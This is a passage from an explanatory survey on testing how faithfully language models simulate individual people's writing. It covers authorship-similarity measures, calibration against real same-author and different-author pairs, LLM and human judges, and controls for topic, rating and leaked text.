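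The conversational prompt reproduced the held-out review word for word for 13 of the 1,600 customers, compared with one for the ordinary prompt. This is most likely because some people post the same text under several products, so the model only had to repeat a review from the history.

The generated reviews were also far too positive. A sentiment classifier labelled 69 of the 400 real reviews as negative, but only 6 of those that GPT-4.1-mini wrote from the ordinary prompt. The conversational prompt raised this to 10, and a version that used the model's own failed attempts as the rejected reviews raised it to 31. The generated reviews are too positive partly because the model is not told whether the customer liked the product. Most reviews are positive, so "positive" is a sensible guess for each customer, but guessing it every time produces a group with almost no disappointed customers.

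### Identifiability and detectability

A tester can evaluate a simulated person's writing as a whole instead of comparing single reviews. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) does this with two separate measures. Identifiability is how well a simulated person's output can be told apart from that of other simulated people, and detectability is how well it can be told apart from the real person's. A good simulator has high identifiability and low detectability.

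Helm and Dassori simulated 17 members of the US Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. GPT-4o-mini played each member using a short biography and a searchable collection of that member's public statements. They asked each simulated member the same 30 questions about monetary policy and trained a classifier to identify who had given each answer. Random guessing would be right 5.9% of the time. When the model had only the biography, the classifier was right 13% of the time on average, and for five members it did worse than guessing. When the model also had the three most relevant statements for each question, the average rose to 48%, and no member was below 30%.

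For detectability, they held out 40 real statements by each member, showed the model the opening words and had it finish the sentence. Another classifier then tried to tell the real endings from the generated ones. Its score compares the classifier's error rate *R* with the error rate of guessing:

$$\text{detectability}=1-\frac{R}{R_{\text{guess}}}$$

A score of 0 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. The average score was about 0.5 with the biography alone and 0.23 with three statements. If half the sentences are real, a score of 0.23 means the classifier was right about 61% of the time. Two samples of a member's own real statements scored 0.15, and a simulator couldn't reasonably be expected to score lower than that.

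This result is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4o-mini worded both the imitations and the "real" statements. It had condensed passages from the members' speeches and transcripts into single sentences, and the members' original sentences would probably have been easier to tell from the imitations.

Across the 17 members, Helm and Dassori found no significant relationship between how easy a simulated member was to identify and how well it passed for the real one (a rank correlation of −0.17). For example, a simulated Dana who ended every review with "Baker's honour!" would be easy to identify as Dana, but also easy to detect as a simulation because the real Dana never writes that.

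Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, fine-tuned three open-weight models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, then simulated new meetings. Crowdworkers who saw a real excerpt beside a simulated one picked the real one only 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They did not know the speakers, so they could judge only whether the talk sounded human, not whether it sounded like a particular judge or councillor. The simulated speakers were hard to tell apart, and a classifier attributed only 20% to 33% of their remarks to the right person, depending on the model. In *PersonalBench* (2026), by contrast, the generated texts were easy to tell from one another but matched their real authors poorly.

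Identifiability alone doesn't show that a simulated user matches a real person, because generated text can be traced to a persona that has no real person behind it. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network with 43 personas and five open-weight models, and collected 145,090 posts and comments. A classifier that used only words and short strings of letters identified the persona behind 32.6% of them, compared with 2.3% by chance. The personas came from AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so no human writing was involved. Some of the classifier's success may reflect subject matter, since a persona who is an "agent economy analyst" will tend to write about economics.

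In 92% of cases, the same kind of classifier correctly identified which of the five models had written a text. Each model's own style was much easier to spot than the persona it was playing. A test of identifiability should therefore run every simulated person on the same model. If Dana ran on Qwen and another shopper on Gemma, a classifier could tell them apart by the models' styles alone.

Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, measured how distinguishable personas are in customer-service simulations. They invented eight types of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, and had ten models play them in conversations with five service agents. They compared every pair of conversations using short strings of letters from the customers' side. Their score, AUC, is the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two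 by different personas. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is nominally chance.

When the prompt described a customer in the usual way, with adjectives and sample phrases, most models scored around 0.5 or below. A prompt that specified habits instead, such as how often the customer hedges, apologizes or types in capitals, raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.449 to 0.636 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.565 to 0.670. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 0.41 with either prompt.

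The test's design probably explains the scores below 0.5, which would otherwise suggest that a model did worse than giving its personas no style at all. Every persona went through the same five scenarios, so two conversations by the same persona never share a scenario, while one in five pairs by different personas do. If sharing a scenario always made two conversations more alike, personas with no style of their own would score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, close to the Gemini result. The chance score in this test may therefore be nearer 0.4 than 0.5.

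Although the personas were clearer, Konnelly and colleagues noticed that models often followed the style instructions mechanically, for instance by repeating the same effusive thanks or starting sentences with "um". Habits like these make a persona easier to identify, but they would probably also make a simulated customer easier to tell from a real one.

### Why one real review is a noisy target

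Dana's kettle review is only one of many she might have written. On another day she might have left out the beeping and complained about the lid. A simulated Dana who complained about the lid would score poorly against her actual review, despite being a good likeness. Since several different outputs may be valid, *MIRROR* (2026) reports the quality of a personalized text separately from its closeness to the one reference text.

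Reviews by the same real person can also differ in style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used an authorship model to measure the distance between pairs of Amazon reviews. The average distance was 0.197 for two reviews by the same person and 0.371 for two by different people, but the two ranges overlapped. A same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair about 96% of the time. Those texts were around 700 words long, while Dana's kettle review has 20 words, so chance differences in wording would have a much larger effect.

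One remedy is to compare the generated text with several of the person's reviews. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* argues that a person's writing as a whole is a better standard than any single review. An LLM judge scored the paper's generated Yelp reviews both ways. Repeated revision raised the score from 0.50 to 0.59 when the judge compared the text with the real review, and from 0.59 to 0.64 when it compared the text with up to four of the person's past reviews. The judge's instructions differed between the two, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of standard clearly affects how large an improvement looks.

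If a model has read a person's past reviews, comparing its output with those same reviews rewards copying. Gupta and Ishihara gave six models three reviews by each of 100 unusually consistent reviewers, asked for a review of a different kind of product, and checked whether the result was close enough to the three originals to pass as the same author's. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, while GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. But Gemini had copied whole sentences. With the simpler of two prompts, the researchers counted 743 exact sentence matches between its reviews and the originals, compared with 58 between two sets of the reviewers' own reviews. It is safer to withhold several reviews from the model and compare the generated text only with those.

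### How many people and how many reviews

Testing more people averages out the luck of individual reviews. For a percentage such as Hit@5, rearranging the standard-error formula from the recognition test gives the rough number of people needed for a 95% margin of error of ±*E*:

$$n\approx\frac{4p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

where *p* is the expected score. At a Hit@5 of about 40%, a margin of five percentage points takes about 400 people, and a margin of two points takes 2,400.

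Kusano's 400 customers were plenty to show that the conversational prompt helped, since it at least roughly doubled Hit@5, but too few to establish smaller differences. GPT-4.1 scored 20.0% with the ordinary prompt against 16.7% for a random stranger, a gap of less than two standard errors. Adding rejected reviews to its conversational prompt raised the score from 42.5% to 45.0%, a difference of ten customers.

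Repeating a test on the same people can't replace testing more people, because it doesn't show how much the result would change with a different set of people. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* used 2,500 people for each of its three datasets, and the judge's scores varied by only 0.001 to 0.003 between runs. That variation shows only how much the model's output changes from run to run.

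Judging the simulated Dana takes several of her held-out reviews, as in the recognition test. Suppose a good simulation of her comes closer to her real review than a stranger's text does only 70% of the time. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width and chance variation is independent from one product to the next, averaging over four products raises this to 85%, and averaging over ten raises it to 95%. Dana has written only six reviews in all, fewer than the ten needed to reach 95%.

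Studies of other kinds of text had similar results. Helm and Dassori used their simulated committee members' answers to rank them from most to least inclined to raise interest rates. The ranking improved as they added questions, but only slightly after about ten. In the customer-service simulations, Konnelly and colleagues found that personas were easier to tell apart with agents that had longer conversations, although they compared only five agents.

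Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one review to the next. The generated reviews have a consistent positive tilt, so testing 4,000 customers instead of 400 would measure the tilt more precisely but not remove it.

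## Judging whether two texts have the same author

Averaging over many reviews does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. ROUGE-L and BERTScore can give a stranger's review a higher score than a good imitation of Dana's, because the stranger also found the kettle noisy and the imitation complains about the lid. To test whether a generated review sounds like Dana, the tester needs a judge that can compare two texts and estimate whether the same person wrote both. The judge can be an authorship model (one trained specifically for this task), a general-purpose language model, or a person. All of them make mistakes, so the tester should first try the judge on pairs of real reviews, where the right answer is known.

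### How an authorship model learns

LUAR, short for Learning Universal Authorship Representations, is an authorship model that Rivera-Soto and colleagues published in 2021. It turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists are proportional to each other and 0 when they have nothing in common. At first these numbers carry no particular information about authors. LUAR's developers changed that with contrastive learning on millions of Reddit posts. In contrastive learning, the model receives a text, a second text by the same author and several texts by other people. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the two texts by one author move closer together and the others move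 further away. A common formula for the error that training tries to reduce is

$$\text{loss}=-\log\frac{e^{s_{\text{same}}/\tau}}{e^{s_{\text{same}}/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where *s*ₛₐₘₑ is the similarity to the text by the same author, *s*ⱼ is the similarity to a text by another author *j*, and τ is a constant that sets how heavily small differences count. Suppose τ is 0.1, the author's own text has a similarity of 0.7, and two strangers' texts have 0.5 and 0.4. The loss is then 0.17. If the 0.7 belongs to a stranger and the author's own text gets 0.5, the loss rises to 2.17, and the model changes a good deal more.

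The model is given no definition of style, so it can use any habit that separates one Reddit user from another, such as punctuation, sentence length or frequent use of "however". It can also use subject matter, since each person tends to keep posting about the same things.

The formula also shows why a raw LUAR score is hard to interpret. Adding 0.2 to all three similarities multiplies every term in the fraction by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. The loss therefore trains the model to rank the author's own text above the others, but it doesn't determine whether a score of 0.5 is high or low.

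### Floor and ceiling

Gupta and Ishihara compared six authorship models on reviews by the same 2,144 Amazon customers, and their results show how much similarity scores can shift between models. Reviews by two different customers had an average similarity of 0.63 on one version of LUAR and 0.72 on another version trained on a different collection of Reddit posts. A generated review that scored 0.70 against a customer's real reviews would therefore be more similar to them than a typical stranger's review on the first version, but less similar on the second.

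Similarity scores also depend on the amount of text. *PersonalBench* used LUAR on blog posts and found that the average similarity between two different bloggers was 0.398 with one post and 0.626 with five. Chance differences in wording average out in longer samples, which raises the similarity even between different authors.

The remedy is to measure two reference values with the same authorship model, on the same kind of writing and with the same amount of text as in the test. The floor is the average similarity between real texts by different people, and the ceiling is the average between real texts by the same person. A score *s* can then be placed between them:

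$$\text{position}=\frac{s-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

A position of 0 means the generated text is as close to Dana's writing as a typical stranger's, and 1 means it is as close as her own. Both reference values are averages, so a position can fall below 0 or above 1.

The tester also needs to know how well the model separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs. AUC, the score used in the customer-service simulations, measures this as the probability that two texts by one author get a higher similarity than two by different authors. In *PersonalBench*, LUAR had an AUC of 0.76 with single posts and 0.96 with five posts by each blogger. A simpler score based on shared distinctive words reached only 0.54.

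Those posts averaged about 200 words, more than all five of Dana's reviews combined. LUAR probably couldn't reliably recognize even the real Dana from so little text, so a low score for the simulated Dana would be very weak evidence of a mismatch.

### Fifty bloggers and a thousand imitations

*PersonalBench* (August 2026) used this approach to test whether a prompt can make a language model write like a particular person. The 50 people were bloggers who had each written hundreds of posts between 1999 and 2004. For five posts by each blogger, a language model summarized the content in a sentence or two of neutral prose, so that the prompt wouldn't leak the blogger's own wording. Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, then wrote a new post from each summary under four conditions:

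- The control prompt contained the summary and nothing about the blogger.
- The second prompt added five of the blogger's real posts and an instruction to match their style.
- The third replaced the posts with a style profile, which the model had written after reading up to ten of them.
- The fourth gave posts by the blogger, posts by three other people whose style the model should avoid, and measurements such as average sentence length.

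This produced 1,000 texts. For each blogger and condition, LUAR compared the five texts with five of the blogger's real posts. A second model, GLM-4 32B, also judged the texts in two ways, and the last two columns of the table show the results.

| Text compared with a blogger's real posts | LUAR similarity | Style traits found | Judged "same author" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts by another blogger (floor) | 0.626 | 39% | 7% |
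| Real posts by the same blogger (ceiling) | 0.756 | 43% | 30% |
| Generated, control | 0.484 | 38% | 22% |
| Generated, sample posts | 0.508 | 43% | 31% |
| Generated, style profile | 0.502 | 54% | 29% |
| Generated, samples and contrasts | 0.494 | 45% | 36% |

All four conditions scored below the LUAR floor. The best, which used five sample posts, had a position of −0.91. Its imitation was further from the target's writing than a random blogger's was, and the extra distance was almost as large as the gap between the random blogger's writing and the target's own. The four scores differed by only 0.024, and each had a margin of error of about 0.02, so the personalized prompts can't be ranked and barely improved on the control.

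The imitations did differ depending on which blogger they imitated. Generated posts that imitated the same blogger had an average LUAR similarity of 0.932, compared with 0.858 for those that imitated different bloggers. The AUC was 0.918, which means that a pair with the same target was more similar than a pair with different targets about 92% of the time. However, the imitations also shared a style that kept them all far from the real bloggers' writing.

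The generated posts were only slightly more similar to the right blogger's real posts than to a wrong blogger's in LUAR's comparison, with average similarities of 0.497 and 0.459 and an AUC of 0.632. Some of that difference probably comes from subject matter. The control texts scored 0.484 against the right blogger, also above 0.459, although the model had only the topic of one of that person's posts.

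The result might not hold for stronger models. Qwen 3 32B is small by current standards, and the study used a compressed version, which could affect its style. GLM-4 32B gave a similar result on ten of the bloggers, with scores between 0.417 and 0.576 depending on the condition.

LUAR may have been measuring format as well as authorship. Its developers trained it on people's Reddit posts, not on machine-written text. The real bloggers posted lists of links, quoted poems and private notes, whereas the model had to write two or three paragraphs about a summary. For example, one blogger looked back on the previous year by listing links to old entries, while the imitation based on a style profile opened with "Cheers!!!" and went on to general remarks about growth and change. A human ghostwriter who followed the same instructions might also have scored below the floor, and a stronger test would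 include one. This objection doesn't apply to the AUC of 0.918, because all the generated posts had the same format.

### Journalists, office workers and Amazon customers

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) got a more mixed result with 400 authors and four kinds of writing. They gave five samples of an author's work and a summary of another text by that author to six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model wrote more than 40,000 imitations.

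Wang and colleagues judged the texts with authorship models they had trained on other texts by the same authors. An attribution model chose the most likely authors from the full list. The table shows how often its top five included the right person for texts written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with its average success on real texts.

| Writing | Authors | Chance | Generated without samples | Generated with five samples | Real texts |
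|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 10.0% | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Email | 150 | 3.3% | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Reddit | 100 | 5.0% | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 100 | 5.0% | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

The 92.2% for news overstates how well the model imitated each journalist. It scored 87.7% without seeing any of the journalist's writing, probably because each journalist covered particular subjects and the summary revealed the subject. Writing samples made much more difference for emails and blogs, roughly doubling the score, but the blog imitations were still far less recognizable than real posts.

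Wang and colleagues also trained a verification model to predict whether each generated text had the same author as the real text behind its summary. Depending on the language model, imitations passed 95% to 97% of the time for news and 96% to 97% for email, but only 50% to 66% for Reddit and 17% to 21% for blogs. Again, much of the success was not due to the writing samples, since texts generated without them passed at least 93% of the time for news and 85% for email. The two texts in each pair also covered the same content, which makes a match easier.

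Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. This fits Kusano's finding that a longer history hardly helped when it came in one block. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the results worse. For email, it cut the top-five rate from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. Wang and colleagues suspect that samples on one subject show too little of the range of a person's writing.

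The results for blogs are compatible with those of *PersonalBench*, which took its bloggers from the same collection, even though samples more than doubled the share of imitations traced to the right person in one study and made almost no difference in the other. The attribution model had to choose one of 100 people and could not label a text as machine-written. If every imitation has the same machine-like style, that style doesn't favour any candidate, so the choice depends on the small differences between imitations. LUAR's measure of similarity to real posts, however, includes that style. The verification model could also reject an imitation, and it rejected about four in five of the imitated blog posts. Both studies therefore indicate that samples move the output in the right direction, but that imitated blog posts remain far from the real person's writing.

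Gupta and Ishihara (November 2026) used reviews, which neither of the other studies did, and tested newer models. The generated review was about a different kind of product from the samples, so shared content was less of a problem than in the verification test. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews passed as the real reviewer's about a third of the time, largely because it copied sentences, and none of the other five models exceeded 2.5% overall.

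These pass rates should also be compared with how often the real reviewer and a stranger would pass. The real reviewers pass 100% of the time, because Gupta and Ishihara selected 100 reviewers whose real reviews were all similar enough to pass. They don't report how often a stranger would pass, but if the distances follow a bell curve, their averages and spread imply a rate of very roughly 7%. Apart from Gemini, the models therefore seem to have passed less often than a random customer would.

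Converting their distances to similarities puts the two LUAR studies on one scale.

| Model | Writing | Similarity | Position (0 = stranger, 1 = same person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Amazon reviews | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Amazon reviews | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| GPT 5.2 | Amazon reviews | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Amazon reviews | 0.52 | −0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Amazon reviews | 0.51 | −0.68 |
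| GLM-4 32B, best condition | Blogs | 0.58 | −0.38 |
| Qwen 3 32B, best condition | Blogs | 0.51 | −0.91 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was about as close to its targets as strangers are, and most of the other models were further away. The pattern from the old blogs therefore also appears in product reviews by much stronger models. However, these models date from late 2025 or early 2026, and several have successors.

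Ordinary customers would probably be harder to imitate than these 100. For five of the six models, reviewers whose reviews varied more were significantly harder to match, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.66. An unusual style made no reliable difference. Dana might therefore be easier to imitate because her reviews are consistent, but her fragments and dry jokes might not help.

Part of that steadiness comes from repetition, since the real reviewers sometimes reused whole sentences from one review to another. Every model except Gemini repeated fewer sentences than the reviewers did. One of the two prompts included a strict instruction not to copy, which could remove some of the pet phrases that make a person recognizable.

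### Language models as judges

A tester without an authorship model can simply ask a language model whether two reviews have the same author. This is cheap and the judge can give reasons, but the table from *PersonalBench* shows how badly it can go. GLM-4 said "same author" for only 30% of pairs that really were by one blogger, and for 7% of pairs by two. For a judge that only answers yes or no, AUC depends on the difference between those rates:

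$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.30-0.07}{2}=0.615$$

LUAR reached 0.76 with one post from each side. Worse, GLM-4 accepted two kinds of imitation more often than the bloggers' own writing, and it accepted 22% of the control texts, which had no style to copy. Topic probably explains this, although GLM-4 was instructed to ignore it. Each generated text covered the same subject as the post it was paired with, whereas two real posts by the same blogger usually cover different subjects.

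The other score from GLM-4 was circular. GLM-4 read ten posts by a blogger, wrote five yes-or-no questions about the style, and checked how many of the five traits a new text had. Texts generated from a style profile had 54% of the traits and the bloggers' real posts had 43%, so by this measure the imitations matched the bloggers' style better than their own posts did.

Suppose the judge identifies five habits in Dana's reviews: she writes in fragments, gives a measurement, makes a dry joke, mentions the price and ends with a verdict. Her real review of the kettle has only the first three. A model simulating her from a profile that lists the same five habits will put all of them into every review and get full marks. The judge and the profile both rely on a language model's idea of what stands out in her writing, so the score mainly measures how well the simulating model follows a list.

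The trait lists were unstable. GLM-4 listed five traits for each of ten bloggers, three times per blogger, and two lists for the same blogger shared fewer than two traits on average. The mean overlap was 0.22, calculated as the number of shared traits divided by the number of distinct traits across both lists.

Which method wins therefore depends on the judge. There was no clear winner on LUAR, the style profile did best on the trait score, and the prompt with contrasts did best on the same-author question. Across the 1,000 texts, the correlation between LUAR similarity and the trait score was 0.013. Neither had a correlation above 0.07 with a third measure, which compared how often texts used common words such as "the" and "but". A tester therefore can't substitute one measure for another. The low correlations don't prove that the measures are unrelated, though, because scores for single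 texts are noisy and all the generated texts fell within a narrow range on LUAR.

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more basic skill, identifying who is speaking. The researchers took two-turn dialogues from English novels, Chinese scripts and educational videos, hid the second speaker's name, and gave the judge four or five candidates with descriptions. For the novels and scripts, the wrong candidates were the characters most similar to the right one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time, while 20 volunteers averaged 90.8%.

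In one dialogue, Harry Potter wonders to himself why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies, addressing him by name. Ron is the obvious speaker, but a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked what was happening in the conversation and chose Hermione because the reply sounded careful and logical.

The gap between 68.8% and 90.8% is only a rough measure of how far models trail people. Zhou and colleagues had removed every question on which another model, Qwen-max, was more than 50% confident of the right answer, which made the set harder for models in particular. The volunteers saw a different selection of questions, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Identifying a fictional character from a description is also quite different from recognizing an ordinary shopper's prose.

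Newer models are also much better at identifying authors. Claude Fable 5.2, which named the writers of 55% of the anonymous peer reviews in the study by Desai and colleagues, would probably be a far better judge than GLM-4. A tester should still measure its floor and ceiling on real pairs. This matters more when developers train a simulator on the judge's verdicts, because training can exploit the judge's errors.

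Identifying an author is also different from knowing what that person would think of a text. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 21 computer science researchers who used a personalized research assistant. The assistant built a profile of each researcher from five papers, suggested ways to tailor its answers, and wrote reports. The researchers said which parts they liked and disliked, and four LLM judges tried to predict those reactions. The judges had the same background material as the researchers, plus definitions of the possible faults and six worked examples.

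For each disliked item, the test included two that the same person had liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better than that. The result may not carry over from research reports to reviews, and Balepur and colleagues say that a better prompt or a specially trained judge might succeed. Still, 17 of 31 papers on personalization at a major 2025 conference used LLM judges, and only two of the 31 ran studies with real users.

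### People who know the person

Someone who knows Dana is the obvious judge of whether a text sounds like her. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had friends judge this in live conversation. In their Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two people under false names. One is the target, a friend of the interrogator who behaves normally, and the other is an impersonator pretending to be that friend. The three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and may not quiz each other about private memories. The interrogator then says which one is the friend.

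Ten groups of three friends played 30 rounds with no AI involved. Interrogators were right in 17 rounds (57%), which is not distinguishable from chance. Their confidence still averaged 86% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong.

Wellyanto and colleagues then built an AI impersonator of the study's lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and drew on 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, a personality test, notes on his writing habits and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends, who had known him for an average of six and a half years, played without being told that an AI was involved.

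In ten rounds, the AI and a friend of the author both impersonated him, and the interrogator chose the AI as the real author in seven. In another 20 rounds, the AI faced the author himself, and the interrogator correctly chose the author in 13. The AI was therefore more convincing than his friends but less convincing than he was.

Neither the 7 to 3 split nor the 13 to 7 split is distinguishable from chance. Random guessing would produce splits at least that uneven about 34% and 26% of the time, respectively. If friends could pick out the author in 65% of rounds, a study would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The author was also at a disadvantage because he had to hold two conversations at once, while a separate copy of the AI handled each.

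The friends' comments are perhaps more useful than the score. Several noticed that the AI exaggerated the author's habits. It used too many emojis, repeated the same greeting format three times, and said "let's gooooo" early in the conversation, though he usually says it at the end. It also ignored an insult that he would have answered. The model had learned which expressions he uses but not when he uses them, and a score that counts expressions would not detect this.

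How well the judge knows the person makes a large difference. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another study, the Individual Turing Test, in which judges ranked replies by how likely they were to come from a volunteer whose private messages covered ten years. The methods tested failed to convince the volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. In a third study, IMPersona, judges who knew a person chatted with one partner and said whether it was human. The best system, which combined fine-tuning on the person's messages with a layered memory, passed as human 44.4% of the time.

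An acquaintance can tell when a natural-sounding reply is something the person would never say, but a stranger can miss this. With review data, the tester usually can't find Dana's friends and has to recruit strangers. They can compare the texts if they are given her five past reviews, but they may still not do well. Expert annotators averaged 64% on the four-way choice of microblog replies.

### Passing as human and passing as Dana

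If the judges know nothing about Dana, they can only decide whether a review seems human. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* by showing 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews. OpenAI's o1 wrote the rest, with instructions to vary the length, use some slang and make occasional spelling mistakes. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, recognizing 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the fakes.

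Seven language models did the same task and scored between 35.6% and 50%. Most of them labeled nearly everything real. Grok 3 labeled everything real, which gave it exactly 50%, and o1 recognized barely 1% of its own fakes.

A developer could truthfully advertise these reviews as indistinguishable from human writing, but that result doesn't measure fidelity, because o1 was not imitating anyone in particular. Similarly, kettle reviews A, C and D all pass as human because real people wrote them, but Dana wrote none of them.

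Conversely, an imitation can carry some trace of the right person and still be recognizable as machine-written. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the attribution model put the right blogger in its top five for 38% of GPT-4o-mini's imitations, compared with 5% expected by chance and 16% for imitations written without samples. But GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, labelled fewer than 1% of those imitations as human.

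The title of the paper by Meng and colleagues describes fake reviews as indistinguishable to machines as well as humans, but the paper's experiments support the claim about machines only for general-purpose models with no training for the task. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on little more than word counts, and it correctly identified over 95% of the human reviews among the output of six language models. However, it had much more text per review to judge from, about 700 words compared with an average of about 50 in the fake-review study.

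## Ruling out topic, rating and leaked text

The test can be unsound even with a perfect judge of authorship. A model can pick Dana's kettle review without learning anything about Dana if the review differs from the other candidates in a simple way, such as topic or rating, or if the prompt contains part of it. The tester can prevent much of this by choosing better distractors. Rerunning the test with someone else's history then shows whether Dana's own history made any difference.

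### Passing without knowing Dana

Suppose the tester takes distractors from random customers. The candidates are Dana's kettle review and reviews of a phone case, a dog lead and a crime novel. Dana's past reviews are all of kitchen goods, so the model picks the kettle review, as it would for any customer who had reviewed kitchen goods. The recognition test therefore uses only reviews of the same product.

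*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4 mini read one conversation by each of 147 people and tried to pick another conversation by the same person from four candidates. It was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But the other three candidates came from random people, so the model may have just matched topics.

Reviews of the same product can still differ in star rating and length, and the four kettle reviews used as an example so far are not matched on either. Dana's past ratings average 3.8 stars, so B and C, with three stars each, are closer to her average than A with five or D with one. Her past reviews average 13 words, and B, with 20 words, is closer to that than C, with 23. A rule that used only star ratings and word counts would therefore correctly pick B without reading the text.

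The tester can remove this shortcut by choosing distractors with the same star rating and nearly the same length as the held-out review. But Dana's strictness and brevity are part of what she is like, and matched distractors don't test whether the model captures them. The tester should therefore ask for her star rating in a separate question, and report scores with both matched and ordinary same-product distractors.

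The prompt can also contain the answer. Suppose a developer has a language model summarize all six of Dana's reviews, including the one of the kettle, and the summary mentions that she "dislikes appliances that beep". B is the only candidate that mentions beeping. A shop's product description can cause the same problem if the shop compiled it from customer reviews. In *PersonalBench*, including the real post's first sentence in the prompt raised the share of unpersonalized texts judged "same author" from 22% to 50%.

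To keep text from the held-out review out of the prompt, the tester should write the persona only from reviews before the cut-off date and take the product description from the manufacturer. It also helps to search the prompt for any run of four or five words that appears in a candidate review. The tester should drop customers whose held-out review is already in their history. Matching on shared wording is also less useful when a distractor echoes the history as much as the real review does.

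Finally, the model may recognize B from its training data, so the held-out review and the distractors should all date from after that data ends. If only Dana's review were new, the model could pick the one text that wasn't in its training data, or rule out the others because they mention an old price.

A model may also have learned about the product itself in training. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), models played personas described as unfamiliar with certain items, and rated real items and invented ones with similar names. Favourable real items still scored 0.32 points higher on average than their invented counterparts. If this kettle were notorious for running hot, a model might write complaints about the temperature whichever reviewer it was simulating. That would not help it choose between four reviews of the same kettle, but it could improve a generated review, so the generation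 test needs a comparison review written without any review history.

### Distractors by similar people

Even when the candidates are matched on product, rating, length and date, Dana may stand out as the only home cook among them. Good distractors therefore come from people like her, who bake, buy similar things and write short reviews.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *StreamProfileBench*, found that models reject some types of distractor much less reliably than others. They gave 14 models posts by users of five Chinese platforms and asked which topics each user would tag next. The wrong options included topics from the user's history that the user had since dropped, topics close in meaning to the user's interests, trending topics and random ones. The models selected between 48% and 72% of the dropped topics, but less than 10% of each of the other types. The task used interest tags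 rather than reviews, but it suggests that the hardest distractor for Dana would be a stranger's review that mentions things she has written about before.

A simple method, matching by a standard measure of similarity in meaning, also did better than chance on this task. It found 33.6% of the correct tags, compared with 23.7% for random choice and 43.1% for DeepSeek-v3.2, so about half of the model's advantage over chance did not require a language model. A tester can run a similar check on reviews by always choosing the candidate that shares the most words with the history.

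Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE-BENCH*, found that personalized models rely on this kind of resemblance even when it doesn't help. They wrote synthetic chat histories in which the relevant evidence was unrelated to the subject of the question, such as talk about sport that revealed a personality trait. Fine-tuning for personalization mainly strengthened superficial associations between history and answer.

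Another useful check is to show the model the four candidates without any history. It should then be right about 25% of the time, and a higher score means that something in the candidates reveals the answer. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) made a similar comparison for product recommendations, with and without the customer's request, in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* They found that measured agreement with the reference answer depended partly on how they had built the list of options.

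The distractors should not be too similar. If one came from someone almost exactly like Dana, even her friends might fail the test, and a low score would not be evidence against the model. Human judges or a good authorship model can show whether the differences are still large enough to detect.

### Giving the model someone else's history

In the wrong-user control, the tester keeps the same four candidates but gives the model another customer's history. For example, the model might read five reviews by Marcus, who reviews fishing tackle, and answer as him, while the tester still counts B as the right answer. If the model is right for 45% of people when given their own histories and 27% when given random strangers' histories, it seems to have learned something about each person.

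The same swap is possible for any recorded behaviour, including the purchases and watch times in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026). The swap's weakness is that Marcus differs from Dana in more than identity. He reviews reels and waders, so his history contains no evidence about kitchens, and that alone could explain some of the fall from 45% to 27%. Priya, another home baker who gives middling ratings and writes short reviews, would be a harder comparison. If the model picks B as often with Priya's history as with Dana's, it has recognized a type of customer rather than Dana herself.

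Several studies of this problem use LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language models that Salemi and colleagues published in 2024. Its tasks include choosing citations, categorizing news, tagging films, predicting Amazon star ratings and writing headlines. Each task comes with a person's earlier records, and the model's score depends on how well its output matches a known answer.

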